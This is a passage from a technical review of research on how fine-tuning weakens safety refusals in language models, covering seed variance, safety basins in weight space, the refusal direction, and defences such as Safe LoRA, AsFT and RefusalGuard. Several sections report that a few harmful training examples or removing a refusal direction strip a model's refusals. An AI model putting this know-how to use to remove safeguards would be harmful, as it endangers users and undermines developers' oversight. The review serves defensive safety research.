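*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found a gap of 0.09, or 9 points out of 100, between two seeds. If that gap is typical, the standard deviation between runs is about 6.4 points. Two single runs would then have to differ by about 18 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. With three runs of each method, the averages would have to differ by about 10 points. These thresholds are rough because they come from one pair of runs.

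Testing on a limited number of requests also adds uncertainty. If about half of the replies are harmful, two models need to differ by roughly 6 points with 520 requests, or 14 points with 100, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Giving both models the same requests usually lowers these thresholds. Lee and colleagues generally used 100 requests and drew a different set for each seed, so their ranges reflect some of this variation as well as differences in training.

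Ten of Li and colleagues' 12 comparisons between full fine-tuning and frozen safety layers exceed the 18-point threshold by a wide margin. The exceptions are Llama-2 and gemma-2b on ordinary data, where the gaps were 7.7 and 12.7 points. Kim and colleagues' improvement of about 11 points would also fall below the threshold if it came from a single pair of runs, but they saw the same pattern in several settings and two models. Most of the differences between LoRA and Safe LoRA are even smaller.

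However, no single threshold suits every result, because refusal rates tend to vary less between seeds when a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing. In Lee and colleagues' runs with a few harmful examples, Tulu's refusal rate varied by 31 points between seeds when its lower layers were frozen, but by 4 when every layer was trained. An experiment with refusal rates away from these extremes is more sensitive to real differences but needs more seeds.

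Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, can change the results without further training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite the earlier study of seeds as evidence that temperature substantially affects safety scores. At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most probable token. Suppose one model starts a refusal with a probability of 55 percent and another with 45 percent, and each otherwise complies. At temperature zero, the first always refuses and the second never does, but with ordinary sampling their refusal rates differ by only 10 percentage points. Two models with probabilities of 60 and 95 percent both always refuse at temperature zero, but their refusal rates differ by 35 points with ordinary sampling.

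Lee and colleagues always generated the most probable next token. This makes their tests repeatable, but a refusal rate near zero doesn't mean that refusals have become very improbable. Testing the same models at several temperatures would show whether freezing layers preserved some tendency to refuse that their main score didn't measure.

### The shift in a model's answers

Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, link forgetting to how far training shifts the probabilities of a model's answers, rather than to how many weights it changes. They argue that online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers during training and the successful ones become more probable, causes less forgetting than other fine-tuning.

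Suppose a model gives a correct answer in a familiar style with probability 0.5, a correct answer in an unfamiliar style with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. Rewarding both correct styles could remove the wrong answers and keep the two styles in their original proportions, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model of 0.51. Supervised training on correct examples in the unfamiliar style could make the model always answer that way, with a divergence of 2.30. Both models would answer every question correctly, but the second would have moved much further from its original behaviour.

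Two models with equal Rouge-L scores, one trained with frozen layers and one without, could also differ in how far their answers have shifted from the original model's. If freezing the safety layers preserves refusals only by keeping that shift small, a lower learning rate or a different training method might do the same with every layer trainable. Researchers could measure each model's divergence from the original on ordinary task prompts, then compare refusals at equal divergence as well as equal task gain. Any remaining gap in refusals would be evidence that the position of the frozen layers matters apart from the size of the shift.

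Applying this account to refusals is an extrapolation, because a small shift on ordinary questions does not guarantee a small shift on harmful ones. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* addresses safety more directly, arguing that a model keeps its safety guardrails under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. It also describes the safety effects of such training as largely unexplored. Even if this method clearly preserved safety better than supervised training, that would not show which layers a developer should update, since reinforcement learning can change every weight too.

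## The direction of the update and the shape of the safety loss

Two updates of the same length can damage refusals by very different amounts, depending on their direction. A model's weights can be pictured as one point in a space with billions of dimensions, called weight space, and an update as an arrow from that point. On this explanation, the point can move a long way in most directions before refusals fail, but only a short way in a few. Full fine-tuning would then weaken refusals more because updating every layer gives training more ways to move in those few directions.

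The second-order expansion of the safety loss shows how much the direction of an update could matter. Suppose the loss curves steeply and equally along 1,000 directions in the space of the 6.5 billion weights in Llama-2-7B's layers, and is flat along the rest. A random update is spread over all the directions, so on average it raises the loss about 6.5 million times less than an equally long update along a steep one. The increase grows with the square of the update's length, so a random update would need to be about 2,500 times as long to raise the loss by the same amount.

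### Random moves and the safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested random moves on four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They drew a random direction d, scaled it to the size of each layer's weights, and measured

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where θ is the aligned weights and S is the share of 80 harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. At α = 0.1, every layer has moved by a tenth of its own size.

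Near the aligned weights, S stayed about as low as in the original model, but further out it rose almost like a step. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the "safety basin", a term Kim and colleagues later adopted. Scores on three MMLU subjects instead declined gradually from the start. The models still wrote fluent text after they stopped refusing, so a general breakdown of language doesn't explain the sudden rise in S.

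Peng's team then fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The share of 520 harmful requests that it failed to refuse rose from 0.2 percent to 85.2, 90.2 and 95.4 percent respectively. When they added 100 examples of safe behaviour to the 100 harmful ones, the model kept its refusals, even with ten training passes instead of five. The longer run therefore weakened refusals less, but they did not report how far the weights moved in either run.

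Peng and colleagues also plotted the harmful fine-tuning run along the straight line from the aligned weights to the fine-tuned ones, and described training as dragging the model out of the basin. They chose this line because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the path of training, which is also why random moves reveal little about what fine-tuning will do. The line ends at a model without refusals, so refusals had to fail somewhere along it, and the plot can't show whether distance or direction was responsible.

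Safety under random noise guarantees little about safety after a move in the worst possible direction. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 when every weight received random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. Over 7 billion weights, that noise moves the model a total distance of about 250. But under a standard bound for averages over such noise, a score of 0.9 guarantees only that the average stays at or above 0.5 for moves of up to about 0.004 in any direction. A direction in which the average falls that quickly may not exist, but the noise result doesn't rule it out.

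The harmful fine-tuning by Lee and colleagues removed almost all refusals, though it could move a weight by only about 0.0015, by the rough estimate of learning rate times steps. That is half the size of the noise that Qwen withstood. This also suggests that an update's direction matters as well as its size, but the comparison is weak evidence because the models and optimisers differ.

### The direction from base to aligned weights

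In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured, on a relative scale, how far a model's weights could move in different directions while the model stayed safe. They defined the alignment direction as a chat model's weights minus those of its pretrained version. For a harmful direction, they used the update from fine-tuning on harmful examples.

| Direction | Llama-2 | Qwen-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
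| Alignment direction | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |

The models tolerated moves 13 to 67 times as long in the alignment direction as in the direction taken from harmful training. Yang and colleagues call this shape a "narrow safety basin". The difference is good evidence that direction matters, though a direction taken from harmful training is bound to be a bad one. The alignment direction isn't safe without limit either, because following it backwards leads to the pretrained model. Yang's team also computed updates from benign fine-tuning but didn't report how far the models could move in those directions, so that comparison is missing.

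Yang and colleagues also argue that harmful updates lie at right angles to the alignment direction. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. By a formula in Peng and colleagues' paper, two random directions in the whole weight space should have a similarity of about 0.00001, so Yang's figures probably come from comparing smaller pieces of the weights. The argument is weak because almost every direction in a space this large is nearly at right angles to any given one. An update that teaches a model to sort news articles would also be nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, so the angle alone can't identify a harmful update.

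### Correcting or penalising the update

Developers were already using the alignment direction in 2024, when Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a correction to apply after LoRA training. For each adapted matrix, they compute

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned and Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying the update ΔW by Ĉ projects it onto the space that V spans. Safe LoRA compares the projected update with the original and uses the projected one only if their similarity is below a threshold. For an exact projection, the similarity equals the fraction of the update's length that remains after projection, so the method changes the updates that lie furthest outside that space. Balancing safety and usefulness well required projecting about 11 percent of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 35 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Partial unfreezing, by contrast, selects layers before training.

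The algebra makes it hard to say why the method works. If V is a square matrix of full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square, so any effect of the exact formula depends on V lacking full rank or on rounding in the computation. Hsu and colleagues also offer a version about 250 times faster to compute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. This version isn't a projection and can shrink an update as well as change its direction. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model had an average harmfulness score of 1.055 on a scale from 1 to 5 with this version, compared with 1.18 with the exact formula. Some of that protection may come from shrinking the update, since Lee and colleagues restored some refusals by shrinking an update without changing its direction.

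Later tests of Safe LoRA gave mixed results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that its advantage over LoRA shrank when they selected the most accurate version of each model. Yang and colleagues found that it protected Llama-2 well until harmful examples made up a fifth of the data.

Yang's own method, AsFT, acts during training by adding a penalty to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖₂

Here C⊥ removes the part of the update along the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an update is 3 units along the alignment direction and 4 units perpendicular to it, the penalty is 4λ. Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained with rank-8 LoRA on 1,000 examples, a mix of harmful examples and news-classification examples. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies.

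| Harmful share of the data | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 16.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 24.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

Task accuracy averaged 83.8 percent with AsFT, 83.3 with LoRA and 81.0 with Safe LoRA, so AsFT preserved refusals without preventing the model from learning. When the training data contained no harmful examples, there was almost no damage to prevent, so the result mainly concerns contaminated data. When 10 percent of the examples were harmful, AsFT also lowered the rate of harmful responses for Llama-3-8B from 73.6 to 15.2 percent.

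Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead left the harmful rates high. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the narrow basin, but a simpler explanation also fits. If nearly all of an update lies across the alignment direction, penalising movement across it limits almost the whole update, while penalising movement along it limits almost none. A run with an equally strong penalty on the update's total length would distinguish the two explanations. Their closest comparison is with Lisa, which limits drift. The better of Lisa's two versions averaged 14.5 percent unsafe replies, compared with 4.1 percent for AsFT, but Lisa also differs from AsFT in other ways.

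Springer and colleagues argue that even if training avoids the sensitive directions at the start, the curvature of the task loss can push later updates into them. Suppose x is a harmless direction, y is a sensitive one, and the task loss near the start is −x + cxy. The slope along y is zero at first, so training moves only along x. After training for time t, x has grown to about t, the slope along y is about ct, and y has drifted by about ct²/2. The safety loss rises with the square of y, so doubling the training time multiplies the increase in safety loss by about 16. A penalty applied throughout training could counter this drift, but checking only the first few updates would not detect it.

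### Directions inside the model's vectors

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified another kind of direction, which lies in a model's internal vectors rather than its weights. They computed it as the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the internal vectors stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-2-7B, this direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, whereas a direction in weight space has billions. Many different weight updates can therefore weaken the same refusal direction.

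*RefusalGuard* replaces the single direction with a small set of k directions and tracks how far that set turns during fine-tuning. With B₀ for the original set and Bₜ for the set found again at step t,

drift = 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖∗

The last term is a sum of cosines, one for each of the k angles between the two sets. Drift is 0 if the sets span the same space and 1 if they are at right angles. The table gives the drift in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comparison method, ReFT, trains small edits to the internal vectors without changing the weights. RefusalGuard adds a penalty on edits along the refusal directions.

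| Method | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Under ReFT, drift peaked at layer 16, halfway up the network and close to the recovery depth of 15 that Lee and colleagues found in the same model. The paper doesn't name the training data behind these figures. Since ReFT changes no weights, the pattern may differ under full fine-tuning.

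As drift rose from 0 to 0.31 during training, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 7 to 41 percent. This correlation alone doesn't show that drift caused the increase, so the runs that varied the penalty's strength are better evidence. A moderate penalty cut the final drift to 0.11 and the share of successful attacks to 12 percent, while the task score fell only from 0.781 to 0.772.

The benign runs used GSM8K, and the safety tests came from three benchmarks.

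| Model | Successful attacks, LoRA | Successful attacks, RefusalGuard | GSM8K accuracy, LoRA | GSM8K accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39–46% | 5–7% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |

Training Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions or general instructions gave similar results. The protection is large relative to the loss of 2 to 4 points in accuracy. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a harmful rate of only 6.9 percent after training the same model on school mathematics with LoRA, though they used a different judge, test questions and training settings. The LoRA runs in *RefusalGuard* may have been unusually damaging, which would leave more for the penalty to repair.

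### Evidence for a preserved loss landscape

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning leaves the structure behind safety largely in place. They calculated the loss on each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two sets of losses. The correlation was 0.99 after LoRA on all three models they tested, and 0.85 to 0.99 after full fine-tuning. On ordinary data it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

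These are correlations between losses, and a model can lose its refusals while the correlations stay high. If the losses on three texts fall from 6, 8 and 10 to 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is 1, although every text has become much more probable. HEx-PHI also consists of requests without answers, so the losses may measure how predictable the requests are and give little information about how the model would reply. Bach and colleagues' harmful rates for the LoRA models, measured on 382 AdvBench requests, show the gap between the correlations and the models' behavior.

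| Model | Method | Loss correlation | Harmful rate | ARC-Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | LoRA | 0.992 | 21.4% | 44.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.852 | 52.0% | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.995 | 25.5% | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full fine-tuning | 0.990 | 42.0% | 51.6 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 answered 0 percent of harmful requests and Llama-3.1 answered 1.4 percent. After full fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 answered 42 percent, despite a correlation of 0.990.

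LoRA produced lower harmful rates than full fine-tuning, but the Llama-2 comparison is hard to interpret because full fine-tuning again damaged the model's general ability. The fully fine-tuned model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that usually have four possible answers. Llama-3.1 kept its general ability, so its 16.5-point gap in harmful rate is more informative. However, Bach and colleagues don't give the learning rate for full fine-tuning, and the gap is slightly smaller than the 18 points needed to distinguish two single runs under the earlier rough estimate.

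Their repair method provides better evidence that refusals remain within reach. It looks for an update that raises the loss on harmful text without raising the task loss much:

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harmful

H is the curvature of the task loss, so the update moves the weights furthest in directions where the task loss is flat. With gradients from 50 harmful examples, the update lowered the harmful rate of the LoRA-trained Llama-3.1 from 25.5 to 3.0 percent. In the fully fine-tuned models, the rate fell from 42.0 to 10.5 percent for Llama-3.1 and from 52.0 to 22.5 percent for Llama-2, with little change in general ability. The direction of the update clearly mattered to the repair, because simply climbing the gradient of the harmful loss raised that loss further but left the harmful rate at 24.5 percent and damaged other skills.

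The repair was incomplete. When Bach's team made the models begin with the first four words of a harmful answer, the repaired Llama-3.1 continued harmfully in 63.0 percent of cases, compared with 47.4 percent for the original. Restoring refusals with a small change also doesn't show that the original mechanism survived.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe and colleagues (2025) question whether safety has directions of its own. They report that the parts of weight space that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour. Wei and colleagues saw a similar overlap in individual weights. If the overlap is general, no penalty can block all the damaging directions without also blocking some learning. AsFT's undiminished accuracy at sorting news articles doesn't refute this, because a model can learn that task with a small change to its weights. RefusalGuard's loss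 of accuracy on mathematics is closer to what Ponkshe and colleagues would predict.

### From steep directions to frozen layers

None of the fine-tuning experiments in weight space or on internal vectors compared full fine-tuning with partial unfreezing.

| Work | Fine-tuning methods with reported results |
|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Full fine-tuning |
| Hsu and colleagues | LoRA, with and without the projection |
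| Yang and colleagues | LoRA, with and without safety methods |
| *RefusalGuard* | LoRA and edits to internal vectors |
| Bach and colleagues | LoRA and full fine-tuning |

Yang and colleagues state that AsFT also works with full fine-tuning but give no figures. The claim that updating more layers does more damage is therefore an inference from the shape of the safety loss.

How much freezing layers would help depends on where the steep directions lie. Suppose there is one steep direction, spread evenly over 32 layers. Freezing 18 of them leaves 14/32 of its squared length open to training, which cuts the steepest available curvature by 56 percent, but training can still do the same damage with a move about 1.5 times as long. If the steep direction instead lies almost entirely in a few middle layers, freezing those layers blocks nearly all movement along it, while freezing others does almost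 nothing. The first case resembles what Lee and colleagues saw with purely harmful data, where the unfrozen layers moved further and refusals still vanished. The second resembles Li and colleagues' results on ordinary data.

Training only some layers still leaves many ways to change how strongly the model writes along the refusal direction. In each layer of Llama-2-7B, two matrices write directly into the running vector, one with 4,096 inputs and the other with 11,008. Training can therefore change a layer's output along the refusal direction in 15,104 independent ways, or about 483,000 across the network. Training only 14 layers leaves about 211,000. Removing more than half of these ways need not protect refusals if training needs only a few, and it will quickly use those when the data reward compliance.

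Researchers could test the inference by estimating the steep directions of the safety loss in an aligned model and measuring how much of each direction lies in each layer. They could use these measurements to predict which layers to freeze before doing any fine-tuning. They could then check the prediction by comparing two matched fine-tuning runs, one with those layers frozen and one that updates every weight.
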